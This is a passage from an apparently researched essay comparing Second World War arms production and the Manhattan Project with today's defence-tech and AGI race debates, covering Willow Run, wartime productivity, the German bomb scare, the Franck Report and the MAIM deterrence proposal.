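Ford's Willow Run plant produced its first complete bomber in September 1942. Ford's methods required a fixed design, but the army kept changing the B-24 in response to combat reports, and each change meant expensive work on the assembly line. Critics began calling the plant "Will it Run," according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In February 1943, Senator Harry Truman, whose committee looked for waste in war production, announced an investigation because there was "virtually no production" there or at a Curtiss-Wright plant, according to the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943).

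The other problem was a shortage of workers. Edsel Ford, the company's president, told the senators that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces. The plant was far from Detroit, gasoline and tires were scarce, and there was nowhere nearby to live until the government built dormitories and temporary houses. Committee members accepted that design changes and the lack of workers explained most of the shortfall, and they saw great improvement over the year before. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reported that Edsel Ford promised 20 bombers a day by the end of 1943. That September, union leaders still called the plant "one of the outstanding failures of this war" in a letter quoted in the news report *Running Of Ford Bomber Plant*.

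Willow Run's output peaked in April 1944, when it produced 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, or one every 62 minutes. Sorensen had been right about the rate, but the plant reached it more than three years after his night in the hotel. He had overestimated the workforce, which peaked at about 42,500. Even at peak output, the plant made about 17 bombers each working day, short of Edsel Ford's 20. The 18 months that Sankar gives for building and retooling the factories would have passed before Willow Run finished its first plane.

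The output figure also overstates the factory's performance. Ford eventually refused to accept more design changes, so thousands of new aircraft went straight to one of 19 modification centers. Field describes how mechanics there removed and replaced equipment that workers had just installed. He also cites research showing that building aircraft had little in common with building cars, which contradicts both Ford's claims and Brose's explanation of why Ford could do the job.

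In all, Ford made 8,685 B-24s, nearly half of all those ever built, counting 1,893 kits that other companies assembled. Herman's admirers are right that no planner in Washington could have designed the assembly line that built them. But the government owned the plant, bought every plane, housed many of the workers and sent a senator to investigate the plant's problems.

Willow Run is most useful as a warning about design changes. Weapons in Ukraine change constantly as each side adapts, and a factory tooled for one version would struggle as Ford did. Anduril's reliance on software is an advantage if most changes need only new code, but the company will have the same problem as Ford if they need a different motor or radio.

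### Field's case against a production miracle

Alexander Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, accepts that the United States produced an extraordinary quantity of weapons but denies that it became more efficient at manufacturing in the process. He measures efficiency by total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given combination of labor and capital. If a factory doubles its output by doubling its workers and machines, the measure does not change.

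Field compares 1941 with 1948 because prices and products were too distorted in between. Treating 1941 as a peacetime year sounds wrong, given Lend-Lease and the early arms orders, but barely 5 percent of the country's defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by that December. He gives capital a weight of 0.3 and labor 0.7, and subtracts their growth from the growth of output. His 2018 figures for output and labor, combined with his later figure for capital, give this calculation in percent per year:

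1.98 (output) − 0.3 × 6.75 (capital) − 0.7 × 1.94 (labor) = −1.40

A decline of 1.4 percent a year for seven years left manufacturing about 9 percent less productive in 1948 than in 1941. In 2018 Field had put the decline at only 0.55 percent a year, counting only private capital. Including government-owned factories made the decline much steeper, because the same output had taken far more machinery. Leaving them out overstates private efficiency.

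Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, also gives estimates for the war years themselves:

| Period | Change in manufacturing productivity, percent per year |
|---|---|
| 1929 to 1941 | +3.05 |
| 1941 to 1944 | −3.7 |
| 1941 to 1945 | −5.1 |
| 1941 to 1948 | −1.4 |

Field, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), finds that productivity dropped sharply in 1942, when factories were changing products amid shortages and hoarding. It improved in 1943 as workers gained experience, then fell again in 1944 with another round of product changes. Rockoff gives the peacetime example of Ford, whose production fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 when it switched from the Model T to the Model A. In 1942, much of American manufacturing went through a similar changeover at the same time.

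Field acknowledges that the wartime figures are less reliable than the comparison of 1941 with 1948. In 1944 about 40 percent of manufacturing went into munitions, which had no market price. The new B-29 bomber, for example, cost about three times as much as a B-24. Productivity looks good if a B-29 was worth three B-24s, because that would mean no inflation in bomber prices, but much worse if it was worth only two. Commerce Department economists could not settle such questions during the war, so they assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat.

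The economist Robert Gordon disagrees. He calls the war an "economic miracle" whose lessons carried over into peacetime, and writes that "people do not forget." Field replies that people stopped making what they had learned to make. Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 percent in 1948. American companies built 18,482 B-24s but only 742 of the postwar B-52s.

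*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) uses newly digitized records of aircraft production and finds that government orders raised productivity on the assembly lines. The gains came mainly at plants that were short of capacity and had to improve their methods, send work to outside suppliers and reduce absenteeism. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer 2022) covers a much larger collection of military products. It attributes the fall in unit costs about equally to production experience and to technological progress that would have happened anyway.

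These findings are compatible, because the cost of building a B-24 or a B-29 can fall every month even if switching production from one to the other wipes out the savings. For a Pentagon that wants cheap drones, Ilzetzki's result is a good reason to place large orders and keep factories busy, and Field's is a reason to avoid changing designs too often. Sankar's plan to pay for many competing designs would give up some of the savings from making one design in large numbers.

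Field also found that engineers had completed the designs of all the important American warplanes before Pearl Harbor, and all but four had already flown, so wartime factories were mass-producing designs that were ready. Many of the robotic ships and aircraft that Brose wants in the thousands, by contrast, would have to go through design, testing and mass production together. Haste caused problems even with an old design. More than 100 of the 2,710 Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that made Kaiser famous, sank within ten years of launch because of fractures from poor welds.

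Rockoff accepts Field's main finding and finds it encouraging, because hard work and heavy spending can be repeated even if a miracle might not be. He also thinks the war gave American engineers confidence, though he admits that this is hard to measure. His own evidence is slight. His father, a rubber chemist who made the country's first synthetic rubber tire in 1934, applied for successful patents less often during the war and more than twice as often afterwards. But the later patents apparently didn't draw on anything he had learned from war work.

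Rockoff is thinking of the conversion to renewable energy, and Wilson likewise sees lessons for climate change and healthcare. Duncan objects that a peacetime economy has many conflicting purposes instead of the single purpose of a total war. His objection also applies to munitions while the country is preparing for a war it hopes to avoid.

### Whether quantity won the war

A lot of history supports Sankar's description of the rate of production as "the actual weapon." Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on electricity and AI as military technologies, notes that historians credit Allied mass production with much of the war's outcome. But Richard Overy, Phillips O'Brien and Adam Tooze, who have all studied how the Allies won, disagree about how the quantity of weapons produced affected the war.

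Overy comes closest to supporting Sankar. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), he notes that the Soviet Union made more tanks and aircraft than Germany with much less steel. Soviet factories concentrated on a few rugged designs, while German officers kept demanding improvements and German industry made too many models. But Overy rejects the idea that the larger economies were bound to win. He argues that the Allies also had to learn to fight better, with radar, radios, long-range fighters and new tactics, and he gives leadership and morale a large share of the credit.

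Germany was better at mass production than its image as a country of craftsmen suggests. The economic historians Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb examined audit reports from six German aircraft firms. They found that the government had replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. Output then grew steadily, with no sudden jump under Albert Speer, the armaments minister who later took the credit. Anduril's founders also dislike cost-plus contracts, for good reasons, but Germany lost the war despite dropping them years before the United States adopted its own version.

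O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* (2015) is a stronger challenge to the claim that large numbers of simple weapons beat smaller numbers of advanced ones. He argues that the great land battles destroyed little equipment compared with what factories were making. Aircraft and ships took most of the war production of the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, and the Allies won by using them to destroy German and Japanese weapons before they reached the front. They bombed factories and fuel plants, sank cargo ships and forced untrained pilots to fly in dangerous conditions. They did this with long-range bombers, escort fighters and aircraft carriers, which were among the most complex machines of their time. In his account, the United States won with expensive weapons that it could also build in large numbers.

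The B-29 fits his argument well. It had a pressurized cabin and computer-based fire control, and the program cost more than $3 billion. As Willow Run was preparing to make 650 B-24s a month, the government slashed its order because the war was shifting toward Japan and the military needed the more advanced B-29. American companies still built 3,970 of these complex, expensive bombers, while the Air Force later bought 21 B-2 stealth bombers. The wartime choice between quality and quantity was far less stark than the one Brose and Sankar describe today.

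Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), asks whether Germany ever had the choice. It was much poorer than the United States and short of oil, food, steel, foreign currency and workers. Better procurement would not have closed the gap. Because Germany had too little fuel and too few trained crews, it was also fairly sensible to aim for a small number of superior weapons. Tooze doubts the Speer miracle too. He describes how Germany tried to rush an advanced submarine into service by having inland steel firms build it in sections for quick assembly. The boats had serious defects, and hardly any went into action. German planners were as confident in this scheme as Anduril is in its plan to bring a bathtub manufacturer into its supply chain, though Anduril's plan may go better.

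Germany's air war is strong evidence that producing more weapons is not enough. German factories built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year, but the Luftwaffe still lost control of the sky over Germany because it lacked fuel and experienced pilots. Autonomous weapons might ease the shortage of pilots, who need two years of flight training. They would still need fuel or batteries, parts that may come from China, and a way to cross the Pacific.

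So the history of the war supports the companies' warning about empty stockpiles better than their dismissal of exquisite weapons. Sankar's comparison of the modern United States with wartime Germany also looks worse for the United States than he intended. If Tooze is right, Germany's basic problem was a smaller industrial base, which no choice of weapon could have made up for.

### Glickman's charge and the companies' answer

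Susannah Glickman, a historian at Stony Brook University, draws on this history to criticize Palantir and Anduril in *The War Over Defense Tech*, an essay for the New York Review of Books (Glickman, 2025). She accuses them of praising industrial policy while helping to destroy it. She uses "industrial policy" to mean the public funding, research and planning that build up particular industries.

Sankar has said that the Second World War was the work of "founders" such as Jack Northrop, Howard Hughes and Kaiser, and that they resembled the people who start technology companies. Glickman answers that American military power came from "a new and formidable state" built during the two world wars. She argues, much as Wilson does, that business leaders disliked taking orders from that state and tried to erase those years from public memory after the war. She thinks Silicon Valley later did the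 same with the government support behind its own success. Pentagon contracts built up the early chip industry, and In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that the CIA helped found, backed both Palantir and Anduril.

Glickman overcorrects in places. She writes that the government converted all the plants it needed, but Ford's engineers did some of that work. She also puts the war effort at 57 percent of national income, well above the peak of 36 percent of gross domestic product that Tassava gives for defense. Her broader point about the state does not depend on either claim.

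Her argument about the present is more serious. She writes that the companies backed the Trump administration as it cut research, attacked the CHIPS Act (the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories) and drove out civilian staff at the Pentagon, and that none of them seriously protested in public. She also doubts that they can deliver, because venture capital rewards fast growth and early profits, while weapons factories need patient investment. In 2023 the Pentagon promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years under a program called Replicator, but it had reportedly received only hundreds by the deadline.

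Sankar had answered part of this a year earlier in American Affairs. He complained that Americans had revised their own history "in Soviet fashion" to play down cases where state investment had produced new technology, a complaint Glickman could almost have made. He wanted both public and private money to rebuild factories. Glickman portrays him as caring more about software than hardware, but Sankar had written that "we can't shoot software." He argues that software helps factories produce more. He writes that halfway through one year Airbus was on course to build 16 of the 50 A350 airliners it had promised, and that with Palantir's help it built 49. This account comes from the company that sold the software, though the output it describes is physical aircraft. The same essay praised Replicator as an innovative way around bad procurement rules, which now looks premature.

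His essay does not answer the charge about the cuts, most of which came later. A defender could say the administration has its own industrial policy. In 2025 it took a roughly 10 percent stake in Intel. It also became the largest shareholder in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. Glickman dismisses these as one-off deals. Public ownership and a guaranteed buyer are closer to the Defense Plant Corporation than anything in Sankar's manifesto. But the corporation financed factories across whole industries to meet production goals that officials had set, and no comparable goals guide the recent purchases.

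The wartime record undercuts the companies' allies most on inspection. Glickman reports that Hegseth ordered major cuts at the Pentagon office that tests weapons, and the companies want faster purchases with fewer rules. During the war the government put more inspectors and auditors into the factories, and it needed them. The Truman Committee investigated the huge Wright engine plant near Cincinnati and concluded that the company had falsified tests and forged inspection reports. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* reported that more than a quarter of the engines built there failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run. The Army Air Forces had investigated the same complaints for four months and found little wrong.

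## Is there a wartime enemy, and does the comparison help to create one?

In 1942, American factories were arming the country against enemies who had already attacked it. The scientists who built the atomic bomb also had an enemy, Germany, but they badly overestimated its progress toward a bomb, and most of them kept working after it surrendered. China usually takes Germany's place in the AI debate, so it helps to know how the fear of a German bomb arose and what happened when it proved unfounded.

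### The German bomb

In *Why would anyone build it?*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2026) quotes a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham. They thought a uranium bomb would be practically irresistible, but that Britain probably could not use one without killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable as a British weapon. They also thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the bomb, though they had no evidence of a German program and did not think they needed any. Since no shelter would help, they argued that the best reply would be a counter-threat with the same weapon.

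The fear was reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission and, according to HistoryNet, had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. When Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

The German atomic program was small. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Federation of American Scientists partly attributes the program's failure to a quiet agreement among German scientists to play down the chances of a bomb, but many historians doubt that flattering account.

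The Allies learned in stages that Germany was not close to building a bomb. According to the federation, British scientists knew as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get one, but they did little to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they heard. Two Italian physicists told American intelligence officers that a German bomb would take at least a decade, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The best evidence came from Strasbourg in November 1944. An American mission called Alsos followed Allied troops into the city, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university. The scientists refused to talk, but the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

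That convinced Groves by about the beginning of December, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris beneath Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Preston (2017), a Columbia University history paper, argues that the Allies remained unsure until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Both can be right, since Groves could be sure while many of his scientists were not. A group of them in Chicago wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the European war.

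The officials who run a secret program also control the evidence about whether it is still necessary. Aschenbrenner's AGI project would have the same weakness, because researchers at a secure site would depend on officials for news about China.

### The scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, became famous for leaving when the German threat disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

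The story is a little too neat. Rotblat first told it publicly in 1985, and Norris points out that he stayed for about eight months after the dinner. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British partly pushed him out. The British were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and wanted to simplify matters by removing non-British members from their team. Wellerstein finds Groves's remark plausible but somewhat "too perfect."

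Rotblat's explanation of why others stayed is more useful, and it does not depend on his own motives. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some scientists thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat himself had suspected since his arrival that Germany lacked the resources for such an effort, but he kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. Anyone can reason the same way about a rival whose laboratories are closed to outsiders.

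On June 11, 1945, a month after the German surrender, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory completed a secret report for the War Department. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that fear of Germany had been the main motive for American scientists. They then considered how the United States might stay safe by staying ahead, and argued that secrecy would protect it for a few years at most because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They also thought a monopoly on uranium was unlikely to last, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits.

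Their third answer concerns the "arsenal of democracy." They agreed that American industry had proved its strength by arming the Allies. In a nuclear race, though, that strength would only produce more and bigger bombs, and an enemy who feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first, especially if he suspected the United States of aggressive plans. This argument hardly weakens the case for stockpiling drones and missiles, where numbers matter, but it is a serious problem for anyone who expects superintelligence to make other countries' weapons obsolete, because those countries would have good reason to act before that happened.

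Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of many countries, and then offer to give it up under international control. If a race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that such a weapon worked. They thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years later.

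Censors inked out sentences in every copy of the report. Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found its recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog about nuclear policy. On July 17, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which urged Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before using the bomb. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on their own country until Germany's defeat ended that danger. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima.

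Starting the Manhattan Project was still defensible, because nobody in Washington in 1942 could tell how close Germany was to a bomb. But the United States began the project out of fear of a German bomb and continued it after that fear had ended.

### Is China racing to AGI?

According to the journalist Garrison Lovely, nothing in the USCC's 2024 report supported Jacob Helberg's claim that China was racing toward AGI. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

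Lovely then looked at Chinese statements, including the State Council's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which Americans often quote. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the industry, which Lovely converts to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. He cites a market forecast that already put China's AI market at $155 billion in 2030 and the United States' at $224 billion. A government that expected to own machines smarter than any human would presumably have set a higher target. Lovely also cites a Communist Party document from July 2024, which the China specialist Matt Sheehan took as the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

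This is good evidence that the commission had not made its case, which is all Lovely claimed, but it is weaker evidence about China. The plan came out five years before ChatGPT, and many governments have changed their views of AI since. Xi Jinping called for more dialogue when he met President Biden that November, but leaders can do that without meaning it. Lovely also caught technical mistakes, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. Nobody who knew much about AI seems to have checked the text, but the commission could still be right about China.

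Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek describes it as its mission, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's main objective in February 2025. The Chinese government, however, appears to care most about spreading AI through industry, if Luong is right. Her spending figures imply that four American companies outspent China's major cloud providers by about nine to one in 2025, or by at least three and a half to one on the higher estimate of Chinese spending.

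The spending gap is better evidence of what China can afford than of what it wants. China might spend more if export controls let it buy more chips, and DeepSeek nearly caught up with the American leaders despite the gap. China may therefore be trying to catch up, but it is hard to find evidence of a state crash program to reach AGI first, which the comparison with Germany requires.

The Soviet Union of 1945 may be a closer parallel to China than Nazi Germany is. Soviet leaders kept their atomic program small during the war, and Stalin gave it top priority in August 1945, after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. If China's leaders behaved similarly, an American crash program that looked close to success would be more likely to prompt a Chinese crash program than to beat one.

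Part of the AI race would continue even if China dropped out, because OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

### Why a rival might sabotage the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the rivalry with China very seriously and still oppose an AGI Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. They imagine the government sending chips to a compound in the desert, where leading researchers try to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance over other countries. They expect it to fail for these reasons:

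1. China would notice. Satellites could see the compound, and its many Chinese researchers would be possible targets for recruitment or extortion.
2. China would feel threatened whatever happened. If the Americans controlled a superintelligence, China would be at their mercy. If they lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.
3. China could disrupt the work fairly easily, because training depends on chips, cooling, electricity and trusted staff, and an attacker needs to reach only one of them.
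4. The United States could not fully protect it. Burying the data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.
5. China would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a sensible American government would expect this and not begin.

They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack on the other would have been destroyed itself. They think MAIM already exists. One precedent they cite is from the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb.

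Their example of how sabotage might escalate has five levels:

| Level | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and spy on staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Attack data centers or their power plants through the network, or delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centers or their power plants |
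| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff safer. Each side should tell the other which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They want companies to build large data centers far from cities, and rivals to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. They also suggest an agreement not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses.

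The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weak points. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI models improve gradually, so a rival might not know when to act. Inspections would help, but countries would have to agree to them. An attack on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough. They add that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many such attacks.

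That reply makes the theory hard to test. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence are already under way. If so, the theory implies that China should already be sabotaging them. An outsider could not tell whether China is doing so invisibly, is not worried enough to try, or is afraid of the response, and the theory fits all three possibilities.

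The Second World War is a better test than the Cold War of Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that frightened governments attack their rivals' projects. The Allies sabotaged the Norwegian heavy water plant because they feared a German bomb, which supports the claim. But the Germans repaired the plant, and the sabotage delayed a program that was not going to produce a bomb anyway. This suggests that frightened governments may attack the wrong projects and achieve less than they hope.

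The proposal may also make the rivalry worse. A government that follows it would prepare cyberattacks on foreign AI companies in peacetime, and China would probably see those preparations as hostile. Despite these objections, Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the two projects differ in secrecy. No enemy tried to stop the Manhattan Project, because Germany did not know where it was, whereas a congressional commission proposed a similar project for AGI in public.

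### The bomb as a warning

Eric Ross replied to the Energy Department's 2025 post in *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published by Common Dreams. He wrote that the original project was a warning and "no blueprint". He argues that secrecy suppressed the scientists' doubts and that the imagined race with Germany kept them working. He wants a global effort to put AI under democratic control and keep it out of military hands.

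Ross's history is selective. He writes that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the Manhattan Project gathered momentum, which is true, but officials in Washington didn't know it then. He also quotes Frisch and Peierls on civilian deaths without mentioning that they recommended a counter-threat anyway. A bigger problem is that he doesn't explain how to get China to join his proposal or what the United States should do if China refuses.

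His best evidence concerns how much risk the bomb's builders would accept. In 1942 some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later recalled thinking that if the danger was real, it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton set the limit at three chances in a million, and calculations put the actual risk below that. They fear that governments racing toward superintelligence would accept a risk of 10 percent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

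They place Compton's decision after the defeat of Germany, but Ross dates it earlier, when Germany was still winning battles. The earlier date makes the comparison much stronger, because it means Compton was prepared to let Germany win the race even then. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore a reason to stop an American official who would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe to stay ahead of China.

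Tallarita is more pessimistic than Ross. He asks why people at AI companies keep building something they think might destroy civilization, and he looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. Some physicists thought the discovery was inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British team, realized in 1941 that some country would build the bomb sooner or later, and he took sleeping pills every night for the next 28 years. Others feared that the enemy would build it first. Governments wanted the bomb as a mark of national power, and even people who understood the danger could not quite believe in it. Tallarita admits that he has the same difficulty believing in the danger of superintelligence, since a decade of worrying about it hasn't changed how he lives.

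He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people are extremely likely to build it, partly for the reasons that drove the bomb's scientists. But the enemy in their story was largely imaginary, so their reasons explain their behavior better than they justify it. There is also reason to doubt that the bomb was inevitable. Fission was discovered in Germany, which had many good physicists, but the German army decided that a bomb was not worth the effort during the war.

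Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (December 4, 2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. It mainly argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a deep moral and political responsibility. Szilard thought so too. In a cover letter of July 4, 1945, he told colleagues that if they stayed silent about the bomb, they would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis.

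Scientists' influence depends on when they use it. Szilard helped start the American program with Einstein's letter in 1939, when the government knew almost nothing about fission. By July 1945 the army had the bombs and did not need his permission. AI researchers are probably closer to Szilard's position in 1939, because companies compete fiercely to hire them and they can leave for a rival or speak to a reporter. They would lose much of that influence in a single government project that kept their work secret and limited their freedom to quit.

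Religious leaders have also taken up the warning. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican urged governments to halt the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons.

### The answer that rivalry is real

Advocates of a race reply that China and the United States would be rivals whatever anyone called them. China has the world's second-largest economy, a growing military and a claim to Taiwan, and it announced its goal of leading in AI years before American officials began talking about a new Manhattan Project. If the United States slowed alone, Chinese companies would have more time to catch up. Frisch and Peierls made the same point about Germany, and their advice would have looked wise if Germany had been building a bomb.

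Hendrycks and colleagues support this half of the argument. They consider a voluntary pause unrealistic because armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger one. A treaty would not help unless each side could check that the other was complying. Otherwise, each would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on.

These are strong arguments against the United States stopping alone, but they do not show that it needs a crash program. Hendrycks and colleagues accept them all and still reject an AGI Manhattan Project. They prefer to deter China, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and compete by making more chips and drones at home. Someone who fears China could also support better security at the AI companies and stricter export controls, neither of which requires building AGI faster.

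Advocates also need to explain what winning would mean. The essay *Winning Arms Races*, on Gwern Branwen's website, asks what a country would do with a short lead. It could try to destroy its rival's AI programs by hacking or air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival caught up. The United States faced a similar choice during its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It offered international control on terms the Soviet Union refused, did not attack, and lost the monopoly. A lead in AI might be more decisive, but advocates should still be able to explain how they would use it.

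A rival is also much easier to learn about than a wartime enemy. In 1944 American scientists had to wait for an army to reach Strasbourg before they could read the Germans' papers. The United States is at peace with China, so Americans can read Chinese research, download Chinese models and study Chinese companies' accounts, and officials can ask for talks and inspections. China could still have a secret program, but assuming the worst was much easier to justify during the war, when there was no other way to find out.

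### What the language of war and races does

Critics think wartime language makes the rivalry worse. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the idea of an arms race makes limiting AI companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project. Gibbons claims in the title of her article that nuclear analogies are "steering AI policy off course."

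Lovely's precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defense officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. By his account, the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge buildup, although new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four such missiles and the United States had dozens. The Soviet Union was a real and dangerous rival throughout, but the false belief that it was ahead in missiles was enough to change American policy.

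The language's effect on AI policy is harder to measure. The 7 percent shift in opinion that The Strategist reported could decide a close vote, but support for a foreign policy action is not the same as support for an AI budget. People may also react differently to a war they have seen in films than to an obscure crisis.

Congress has been slow to fund even the Genesis Mission and shows little sign of being moved by wartime language. It has probably had more effect where less government spending is needed. Trump's allies used "Manhattan Projects" in 2024 to argue for fewer regulations, and OpenAI used the race with China to ask for protection from state AI laws. A company that wants lighter rules can benefit from having an enemy even if Congress never funds a wartime-scale program.
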